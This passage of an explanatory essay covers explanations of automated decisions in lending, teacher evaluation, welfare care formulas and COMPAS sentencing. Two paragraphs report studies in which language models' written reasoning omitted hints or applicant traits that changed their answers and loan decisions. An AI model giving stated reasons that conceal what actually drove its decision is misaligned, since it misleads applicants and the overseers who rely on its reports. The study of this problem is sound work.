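Denied applicants who receive a single list of reasons in a letter have nothing to check it against. A regulator that can run the model can check the reasons more easily, although with that access it could also test for discrimination directly.

### Do lenders check their reasons?

In 2022, the research organisation FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford tested explanation tools from seven companies on credit models. Some tools identified factors that affected the score, but none was best at every task, and their performance depended a lot on how people used them. So a lender can't assume that the reasons it gives for a denial are accurate just because it bought a reputable tool.

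CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports that examiners found auto lenders that had not validated how they selected the reasons given in their notices, so the lenders had no good evidence that those reasons were accurate. Some of the lenders' models used more than a thousand variables. Examiners told the lenders to test their selection methods, and the lenders have since changed their procedures and submitted validation reports. These findings don't show how common the problem is. The CFPB generally writes "institutions" in the plural to protect their identity, even when a finding may concern only one.

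Such a test can mislead if it changes only one reason at a time. In the example of the missed payments, neither payment would appear to matter, even though changing both would raise the score by 60.

Lenders could also ask a language model to assess an application and state its reasons, which would be easier to read than a list of Shapley values. But the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to exam-style questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and the study didn't test loan decisions.

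*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested language models on simulated decisions about loans, jobs and university places. The models were given pairs of applications that differed in one respect. Across these tasks, comparing the pairs revealed factors, such as how formally someone wrote, that changed decisions without appearing in the models' stated reasons. A lender that copied such reasons into its denial notices could breach Regulation B without knowing it.

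### Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then wrote that he had also received far better terms than his wife. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, looked at the files again and within days raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

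The law gave customers in this position little help. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) notes that lenders have to explain refusals, but not the amount or terms of the credit they grant. The Federal Reserve Board and FTC rules on risk-based pricing require notices for some borrowers who get worse terms, but for credit cards this depends on the interest rate, not the limit. A cardholder can also be entitled to reasons if the bank turns down her request for a higher limit, but Goldman Sachs made new customers wait six months before they could ask for one.

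The department tested for sex bias using data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression analysis to compare women's and men's outcomes while holding their credit characteristics constant. Women and men with equivalent characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or in effect.

The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. In every case the bank could identify factors such as credit score, income, debts or missed payments, and none was unlawful. Spouses often had different credit histories, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage, but many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms.

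This is good evidence that the bank treated similar files alike, but weaker evidence that the limits were right, because the department compared decisions and did not report who repaid. Holding credit characteristics constant also leaves out any unfairness that shaped those characteristics, a problem the department acknowledges in its discussion of credit scoring. The report doesn't publish the size of any remaining differences between women and men, so readers have to rely on the department's judgement that they were small enough.

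The department was more critical of how the bank had treated its customers. Goldman Sachs could explain its decisions to a regulator but had not given those explanations to the people affected. The department thought the bank had been unprepared for surprising results, partly because of pressure to launch the card by a set date.

Goldman Sachs dropped the six-month wait, and Apple began to describe on its website the data used in the decisions. In June 2020 the companies also introduced a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to follow, such as paying down debts, and promises approval to those who complete them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received approval. This is a fairly strong form of recourse, since the bank commits to a result instead of only naming a factor in the refusal.

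For some months, the bank let applicants with little or no credit history submit their record of Apple purchases, and it offered those it approved a credit limit of up to $2,500. It ended the scheme after concluding that the purchase data didn't make its decisions more accurate, which it could not have learned from an explanation of how it used the data.

Better explanations would probably have prevented many of the complaints, but they couldn't have settled whether the bank discriminated.

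### Earnest

The student loan company Earnest sent applicants notices, but some of the reasons in them were allegedly false. In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the company had settled claims about its notices and its lending models. Earnest denies the allegations.

*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement text from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes the alleged problems with the notices. Employees who refused an application by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked educational factors that Earnest's models scored, such as school rank and degree type. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, employees picked another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed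 to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the application, without being able to see how it had reached that decision.

Until September 2017 one of the lending models also used the "cohort default rate", the average rate of loan defaults at the applicant's college. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, this was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Suppose an applicant was denied a loan because of her college's rate, but the menu had no entry for the college, so an employee chose "credit history". She might spend a year improving her credit history for little benefit, and she would have no reason to suspect that the notice was wrong.

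An accurate notice would have told her that the college was a factor, but not that this factor affected racial groups differently. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest never tested its models for such effects. Earnest also allegedly designed one of the models partly to reproduce earlier discretionary decisions by underwriters, who had no written policy on when to depart from a model's recommendation.

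Under the settlement, Earnest must test its lending models for fairness every year and keep records of each application's inputs, the model's prediction and the decision. It must also record missed payments and defaults on the loans it makes. These records could be used to check the models' accuracy as well as their fairness, at least for accepted applicants. The $2.5 million goes to the state, and the Attorney General decides whether any of it reaches consumers.

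Goldman Sachs had a programme for testing outcomes but explained too little to its customers. Earnest, if the allegations are right, neither gave reliable reasons nor tested outcomes. The Earnest case seems worse for applicants, because a false explanation may stop people from asking the questions that a missing one prompts. In both cases it took a public authority with access to internal records to establish what had happened.

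### Reasons without the effects test

In 2022 the CFPB issued Circular 2022-03, under which a lender couldn't excuse an inaccurate notice by saying its algorithm was too complex to understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) addressed a practice similar to Earnest's drop-down menu. It barred lenders that use AI from relying on a sample checklist of reasons when none of them is accurate or specific.

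The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 in May 2025, along with other guidance documents. Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month* counts 67 in all. Lenders still had a duty to give accurate reasons, because the act, the regulation and the commentary on notices all remained in force. CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The withdrawal may have made federal enforcement less likely, but states can enforce these rules too, and Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest two months after the withdrawal.

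The 2026 change to Regulation B went further by removing the "effects test", a check on outcomes. Under this test, a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, unless a less harmful one could reasonably meet that need just as well.

In January 2025, the CFPB reported that its examinations of credit card lenders had found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants, and that the lenders' scoring models contributed to some of the gaps. Examiners used open-source software to look for alternative models. For most of the lenders' models, they found versions that appeared to reduce the gaps meaningfully while predicting about as well. A refused applicant couldn't have learned from her notice that such a model existed,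 even if the reasons it gave were accurate.

The effects test encouraged lenders to collect evidence of accuracy. If a lender defended its model as a good predictor of default, examiners expected the lender to measure how well the less discriminatory alternatives predicted default too. The test did not require accuracy in general, however, and a lender could have passed it with a useless but even-handed score.

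On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule removing the effects test from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Under the rule, as summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, ECOA does not recognise liability for disparate impact, the legal term for unintended discriminatory effects. A neutral factor can still be unlawful if a lender deliberately uses it as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The section on adverse action notices is unchanged, as confirmed in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule.

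Regulation B therefore still entitles refused applicants to reasons, but no longer provides a way to challenge a model for its effects alone. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) reported the concern that, because lenders keep their algorithms secret, outcome statistics may be the only way to detect bias. This holds for most outsiders, but less so for an examiner who can inspect the model. Outsiders will also have less data on small-business loans, because a separate CFPB rule in May 2026 dropped the reasons for refusals from the information lenders must report.

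The legal dispute is about what Congress meant in the 1970s. The CFPB argues that it must align the regulation with the act's wording. NCLC replies that committee reports from the time endorsed the effects test and that regulators had accepted it for about 50 years. It also cites a 2015 Supreme Court decision that allowed claims based on effects under the Fair Housing Act. But that decision relied partly on statutory text that refers to the consequences of actions, and ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics is less clear. The history seems to favour the rule's opponents more than the wording does. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

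The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another suit in Boston's federal district court (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The National Consumer Law Center is one of the organisations representing them.

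An applicant's protection depends on the type of loan and the state. If a bank denies her a mortgage, she can still challenge its model's effects under the Fair Housing Act. For a car loan or credit card, she would need a state law that allows such a claim, as in New York or Massachusetts, or a court willing to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

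## Teacher ratings in Houston and care hours in Arkansas

A federal credit law requires US lenders to give reasons. The Constitution can require US public bodies to give reasons too, because the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take away life, liberty or property without due process of law. "Property" includes some jobs and benefits, such as a post that a teacher can lose only for good cause.

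The duty has practical justifications too. Someone who doesn't know why an office cut her benefit can't tell what to argue in her appeal. An official who has to write down a reason may notice that there isn't a good one. And a court can't judge whether the official stayed within the law without knowing what the official relied on. Of these purposes, only the appeal requires her to understand the reasons, because a supervisor or a court's expert could use a technical explanation that she couldn't understand.

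### Due process and the risk of error

New York City used to stop welfare payments before holding a full hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first. The city also had to tell recipients its reasons beforehand and let them challenge the witnesses against them. Whoever decided the case had to state the reasons and the evidence for the decision.

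Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop a man's disability benefits without a prior hearing. It set out three factors that courts still use to decide how much procedure the state owes someone:

- what the person stands to lose
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

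The risk of error is a question about accuracy, and the justices used statistics to assess it. A brief supporting Eldridge said that hearings reversed 58.6% of the decisions that reached them. The Court thought it more relevant that the agency or a hearing had reversed 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% excluding those the agency corrected at an earlier stage. Even the 12.2% omits wrong decisions that nobody appealed. The Court also warned that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness.

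According to *Mathews*, procedures should suit most cases, not the rare exceptions. A state with an accurate system can therefore argue that it owes people less of a hearing. The agency in *Mathews*, however, had told Eldridge its reasons and let him see his file, so its accuracy justified postponing his hearing but not withholding that information.

Other legal systems treat giving reasons as a duty in its own right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights places this duty on the EU's own institutions as part of the right to good administration. English common law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often impose one, and since *Doody* (1993), a case about prisoners serving life sentences, courts have required reasons where fairness demands them. Canada's Supreme Court required reasons for some important decisions in *Baker* (1999), and under *Vavilov* (2019) courts reviewing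 a decision begin with the official's reasons. The Supreme Court came closer to demanding proof of accuracy in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a case about risk assessment tools used on Indigenous prisoners.

### What Houston's teachers could not check

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS is a value-added model, meant to estimate how much a teacher contributed to her students' progress. Roughly, it compares the growth in their test scores with the state average for the same grade or course, then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. A teacher whose resulting index was below −2 got the worst of five ratings.

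The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), described this method. The numbers here are invented to show how it works:

| Teacher | Students' growth compared with the state average | Standard error | Index | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −3 | 1 | −3.0 | Well below |
| B | −3 | 2 | −1.5 | Below |
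| C | −5 | 3 | −1.7 | Below |

C's students fell furthest behind, yet A gets the worst rating. The index measures how strong the evidence is that a teacher is below average, not how far below she is. Some average teachers will also get the worst rating by chance. If 1,000 teachers were all exactly average and the standard errors were right, about 23 of them would score below −2.

From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district added low value-added scores to its grounds for not renewing a contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It reported that 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of these teachers left in three successive school years. The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone on scores alone, but it had sent some teachers letters recommending termination because of their scores. It also approved severance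 packages for dozens of others it had proposed to dismiss for poor performance and lack of student progress.

Teachers received a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to them, and the share of each student's teaching the district credited to each teacher. SAS kept its formulas and code secret even from the district, which didn't audit the scores. The teachers' expert, the economist Jesse Rothstein, had far more access than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

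A teacher who did find a mistake couldn't get it corrected promptly. The district explained in its answers to common questions that it couldn't recalculate a single score. It would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everybody, which could change other teachers' ratings. The judge, Stephen Smith, worried more about this effect on other ratings than about the cost. If one teacher's wrong score could alter all the others, no teacher could verify her own without the data behind everyone else's.

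Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court overturned those dismissals in 1982 because the urine samples no longer existed and the controllers couldn't have them retested. A description of the laboratory's general methods hadn't been enough, and Smith thought a description of EVAAS wasn't enough either. He allowed the teachers' procedural claim to go ahead. He saw no need to make SAS reveal its trade secrets, because the district could stop basing dismissals on a formula that nobody could check.

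### A correct score and a good measure

Smith used "accuracy" narrowly, to mean that SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching.

They argued that EVAAS scores were volatile, biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, and inconsistent with other measures of teaching. But the constitutional test for such claims requires only that a policy be a rational means to a legitimate goal, and even an imprecise measure can pass. Rothstein had also conceded that there was pretty good evidence that EVAAS scores correlated with teachers' effects on test results.

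A Tennessee ruling, one of those Smith found persuasive, gives a weak argument for a conclusion that may well be right. The court noted that a similar SAS system used a 68% confidence level, and reasoned that this was good enough because a civil claim needs only about 51% certainty to succeed. But a confidence level describes how often a method's ranges contain the true value, not the probability that a particular teacher is below average. That probability also depends on how common such teachers are, much as the precision of a fraud flag depends on the base rate.

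Under Smith's rulings, the federal Constitution might protect a teacher from losing her job over a score she couldn't check, but it probably wouldn't protect her if the score was calculated correctly but was a poor measure of her teaching.

Research on value-added models suggests that this gap matters. In a 2009 study of Florida teachers, Daniel McCaffrey and colleagues found that the correlation between teachers' scores in consecutive years was about 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. If the correlation is 0.4 and scores follow a bell curve, only about 38% of the teachers in the bottom fifth one year will be in the bottom fifth the next, compared with 20% if the scores were random. Some of the movement may reflect real changes in teaching. Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang estimated in 2010 that a system comparing teachers with the average would make errors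 about 35% of the time with one year of data and about 25% with three.

Defenders of the scores reply that imperfect measures can still be useful. Baseball batting averages have a year-to-year correlation of about 0.36, and teams use them anyway. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff reported in 2014 that students assigned to teachers with high value-added scores earned more as adults. This is serious evidence that the scores are informative on average, and it supports using them to decide which teachers to review more closely. It doesn't show that one bad year justifies dismissing a teacher. Their research examined other models and places, so it can't establish how reliable Houston's scores were.

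The obvious way to check the scores locally was to compare them with supervisors' classroom ratings. The teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align those ratings with EVAAS, which the district denied. If the teachers were right, agreement between the two would not have been evidence that the scores were accurate.

The case settled in October 2017. According to the union's announcement, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher as long as she couldn't independently test or challenge them. The district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The settlement gave teachers decent protection in future, but nobody had established which of the earlier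 scores were wrong.

### Fewer hours of care

In Arkansas, the missing explanation did conceal specific errors. The state pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people wash, dress, eat and take medication at home, so they can stay out of nursing homes. For about 17 years, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to allow. From January 2016, a nurse still visited and asked 286 questions, but a formula then put the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Nurses could not move anyone to a different group.

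Seven people sued in state court, and Chief Justice Kemp (2017), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, set out what had happened to their weekly hours:

| Person | Condition | Nurse | Formula | Cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 | 43% |
| Jones | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 | 53% |
| Sanders | Heart failure, kidney disease | 48 | 21 | 56% |
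| Strope | Broken neck | 56 | about 32 | 43% |
| Winston | Severe spinal conditions | 44 | 22 | 50% |
| Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 | 34% |
| Yarra | Amputation, nerve damage | 42 | 33 | 21% |

Jones testified that during the cut she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare meals, and had to stay in soiled clothes.

These seven were not typical. The state's review in May 2016 found that the formula had cut hours for 47% of people and raised them for 43%. According to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, the cuts affected about 4,000 people, but the state produced no data on how large the cuts and increases were. The state had also lost the data it had used to set each group's hours. Senior officials testified that they couldn't explain the formula and didn't know of anyone in the department who could.

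State officials defended the change by arguing that nurses' discretion left room for favouritism and arbitrary decisions, although recipients pointed out that there was little evidence of this. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who developed the underlying method, defended it on grounds of reliability. In the Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, he argues that studies support the system and that it doesn't matter if most people can't follow it, since his washing machine isn't simple either. He had also advised the state to make changes gradually and leave some room for human adjustment, but by his account it ignored him.

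### What came out in court

The first lawsuit, in federal court, concerned an elderly woman called Ethel Jacobs. At the trial in October 2016 her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid, asked Fries to take her assessment and work out by hand which group she belonged to. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state restored her hours.

The company that ran the software for the state had installed a version of the formula that ignored diabetes. Fries later reported that this had reduced care for about 19% of beneficiaries. He didn't consider it an error, since New York used the same version, though he thought the other version suited Arkansas slightly better. The company had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which it admitted was its mistake. Hundreds of people had received the wrong number of hours, in most cases too few.

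So the studies that Fries relied on were about a slightly different method from the one Arkansas was using. Schmidt and Blatt would say that nobody had tested the state's actual process, which combined the formula with the company's code, the nurses' answers and the state's choice of hours.

Ordinary appeals had not uncovered any of this. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and only nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds. People could argue at a hearing that 32 hours were too few, but they could not point to a missing line of code. When officials discovered the cerebral palsy error, some suggested in emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge the cut. Others thought the state should compensate those people.

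The court based its judgment on the state's inadequate notices, not on the errors. Judge Marshall (2016), in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, found for the state on the claim that it lacked clear standards. The case's docket on Justia shows that Jacobs won because of the notices and that Marshall issued a permanent injunction. The state then began to list which of a person's answers had changed since the previous year. This list would help someone whose nurse had recorded an answer wrongly, but it would be less useful to a person with cerebral palsy whose answers were all correct, because the software mishandled them.

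In the state case, the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled on an even narrower ground. It upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs because the Arkansas Department of Human Services had probably failed to give proper public notice of the new rule. The department's notice of rulemaking hadn't mentioned the formula, and a letter had assured beneficiaries that they would continue to receive the same services. In May 2018, according to the department's website, a court barred it from using the formula for anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly. Neither court had to decide whether the formula worked.

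### What patients got back

Jacobs got her hours back, and the temporary order stopped the state from cutting the other seven people's hours again while their case continued. Most people had to wait for the ruling of May 2018, but the department soon got legislators to approve an emergency rule. A court held the department in contempt for this, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in 2019. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that in June 2018 a federal Medicaid official also told the state it could not return to relying on nurses' discretion, which the official called subjective.

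A simpler system replaced the formula in 2019 and, beyond cutting hours, declared many people ineligible. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, a campaigners' account, puts the share declared ineligible at 30%. Arkansas Business' *As Medicaid Denials Surge, Some Question Optum Assessments* gives state figures of 17% for existing beneficiaries and 33% for new applicants. Many lost their care before they could appeal, which is roughly what *Goldberg* had forbidden in 1970. Three people sued and won on appeal, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Huge win for Medicaid recipients in the federal 8th Circuit Court* (2022) reports. The state settled for $460,000 and agreed to change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

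### Idaho's missing records

Idaho built its own simple formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. For one woman, the software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments for her other needs. With these figures, she could have checked the addition as easily as a German can add up her new SCHUFA points.

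The figures came from very poor data. In 2016 Judge Winmill, in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, traced how the state had built the formula. The state began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. In 643 of the rest, the ID number matched nobody in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or absurd, including one that gave a person's budget as $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, 21% of the original number. One region was substantially underrepresented.

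Idaho replied that 733 records were still enough for statistical significance. They might have been if they were a random fifth of the records, but the missing records weren't missing at random, and a larger sample with the same gaps would not have helped. Winmill also thought that so many known errors made unknown ones likely.

The state's own manager estimated that about 15% of the programme's roughly 3,600 participants, or about 540 people, might need a bigger budget than the formula gave them. The state pointed out that participants spent less than their budgets on average, and Winmill answered that an average doesn't make up for individual shortfalls. Staff used to reconsider budgets, and raised them in 62% of cases, before the state abolished that stage. People whose budgets were too low were presumably the most likely to ask for reconsideration, so this figure calls for the caution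 that the Supreme Court showed in *Mathews*, but the state could still have treated it as a warning.

Winmill held that the formula's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their property and so violated due process. This went much further than the Houston ruling, which allowed a poor measure as long as it was rational. The facts were different, since Idaho's officials had admitted that the formula failed some people and had never counted how many, while Houston's experts disagreed about EVAAS. But Winmill also treated testing as something the state owed to participants, and he ordered Idaho to produce a plan to improve the formula and test it regularly.

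He also wanted the state to give reasons. He rejected its third attempt at a notice because an assessor could tick a box to say that she had "verified" an improvement without explaining how. He ruled that participants must be allowed to use the scored assessment booklet at their hearings, despite its publisher's copyright. Most participants couldn't manage an appeal alone, and he thought notice and an explanation would mean little to them without help, so he required the state to find each of them a competent helper before confirming a cut.

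Participants kept their money mainly because the court froze the cuts. An earlier order restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance*. The parties settled in 2016, but according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the participants' lawyers, Idaho has yet to introduce a fair system, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed things up. A magistrate judge has also ruled that a publisher may not keep secret the manual of a tool that Idaho considered as a replacement.

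### Would testing have been quicker?

Disclosure worked in Arkansas and Idaho, but it was slow, and few affected people could have paid the legal fees. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* reports that Legal Aid asked for $151,560 in fees for the Jacobs case and that Marshall awarded half. In Idaho, Winmill awarded the participants' lawyers about $400,000 for four years of work, including the investigation of the formula.

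Arkansas could have found its errors much more easily, and before cutting anyone's hours, by comparing the software's results with a correct calculation. If 19% of people lost care because of the diabetes omission, the chance that a random sample of 15 files would include none of them is 0.81^15, or about 4%. The cerebral palsy error was rarer. If it affected 300 of 8,000 people, the state would have needed to check about 80 files to have a 95% chance of catching it. A single invented patient with cerebral palsy would also have revealed the error, if somebody had thought to include one.

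This test checks the software against its specification. Checking outcomes would have been harder, because no later event proves that someone needed 40 hours a week and not 32. The state could have watched for falls, hospital stays and moves into nursing homes, but by then people would already have been hurt. Counting who lost hours, by diagnosis, would have been faster and might have made the cerebral palsy error obvious. The error would have been harder to see in the overall totals, because 43% of people gained hours.

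Testing also has limits. A study of thousands of teachers could show that EVAAS scores predict little about next year, but it wouldn't reveal that the Houston district had linked one teacher to the wrong students. She would have to find that error herself, from her own file. Testing couldn't have determined how much care Arkansas should pay for, either. The formula ranked people by need, and the state then chose the number of hours for each group, so someone with a correct score could still object that the hours were too few.

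Nebraska has since adopted tools from the same family as Arkansas's, and they have drawn similar complaints. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* describes a man with a breathing tube who lost about half the funding for his day programme, and with it his own aide, when he was moved to a lower tier. Officials have asked for an outside review of how the state uses the tools, but News From The States reports that they refused an oversight committee member's suggestion to pause the cuts until the review was finished.

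## The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS, a US score for the risk of reoffending, has one of the best-documented records of any system used to judge people, although its owner has never published the formula. The company Northpointe, now Equivant, developed it in the 1990s to help prison and probation services decide whom to supervise closely and what treatment to offer. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS has assessed more than a million people since 1998.

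COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, some taken from criminal records and others given by the person being assessed. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives examples, such as whether her parents have been to prison and how many of her friends take illegal drugs. The software then gives her scores from 1 to 10 for general and violent reoffending, and before a trial it also estimates the risk that she will fail to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 8 means that she ranks high in a comparison group, not that her risk is 80%.

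### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing contained his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales. It warned that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

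Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. Justice Bradley (2016) explained in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* why the Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed.

Loomis mainly complained that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret calculation. The court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions about his criminal history with the answers, such as his 12 previous arrests, and he could have pointed out any mistakes. This is roughly what Aisha needed from her bank. But Loomis couldn't tell how much each answer mattered or whether the software had combined them correctly. A year later, the federal judge in the Houston teachers' case thought that a similar inability to verify a score could violate due process.

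Loomis also argued he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case, not on statistics about a group. The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals. For example, Wisconsin's corrections department said that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent. The department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. The court thought judges could likewise weigh the score against everything else they knew.

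Finally, Loomis objected to the use of gender. The state said that COMPAS compared men with men and women with women, while Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor. The court decided that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate in either case. This is plausible in general, but the court accepted it without anyone in the courtroom having seen how the scores were calculated.

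Under the ruling, judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether someone could live safely in the community under supervision, and judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must carry five written warnings:

- The company has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
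- The scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on people in Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The company developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

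These warnings are honest but hard to act on. A judge learns that the score may be too high for a Black defendant, but not by how much. According to the fourth warning, the state lacked the most relevant evidence of reliability, yet the court let judges go on using the score. Studies from elsewhere conflicted. A 2007 report for California's prison service found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2012 study in New York found its accuracy satisfactory. The court said it could not evaluate this research.

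The limits are also somewhat unclear. Judges may use a low score to help keep someone out of prison, and it's difficult to see how they could do that without the score also affecting who is sent there.

Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, said the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The lawyers could answer few of the court's questions about how it worked, and the court had refused to let Northpointe submit a brief. She wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

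The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. He may be right, but people don't always know what influenced them. In a natural experiment with bail judges, Albright (2024) found that an algorithm's recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. This seems to be partly because a recommendation protects judges from blame if the defendant later commits a crime. Those judges saw explicit recommendations and not just scores, so the effect of COMPAS could well be smaller.

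### What ProPublica found in Broward County

Two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where judges saw the scores when deciding whether to release people before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in 2013 and 2014, then matched them with court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, about 4% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out minor matters such as traffic tickets, and treated medium and high scores as predictions that someone would reoffend.

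They had two years of data on 7,214 people. COMPAS classified 65% of them correctly, whereas predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 55%. The results for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black | White |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Missed cases (share of those arrested again whom COMPAS had rated low) | 28% | 48% |
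| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated medium or high risk.

Northpointe replied that a score above the cutoff was about equally predictive for both groups, as the last row of the table shows. If anything, such a score was slightly more often right about Black defendants. Chouldechova (2017) checked the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and found that COMPAS was also approximately calibrated.

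ProPublica's second argument was weaker. ProPublica fitted a statistical model to the scores and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later record. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that this model only approximated COMPAS. The real formula might use age and criminal history in a more complicated way and not use race at all, so ProPublica had in effect produced an unfaithful post-hoc explanation. The company could have settled this by publishing its formula, but it gave ProPublica only the basics. The figures in the table don't depend on the disputed model.

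### Why both sides' numbers were right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were describing consequences of the same arithmetic. Write p for the base rate and m for the share of cases missed. Then:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − m)

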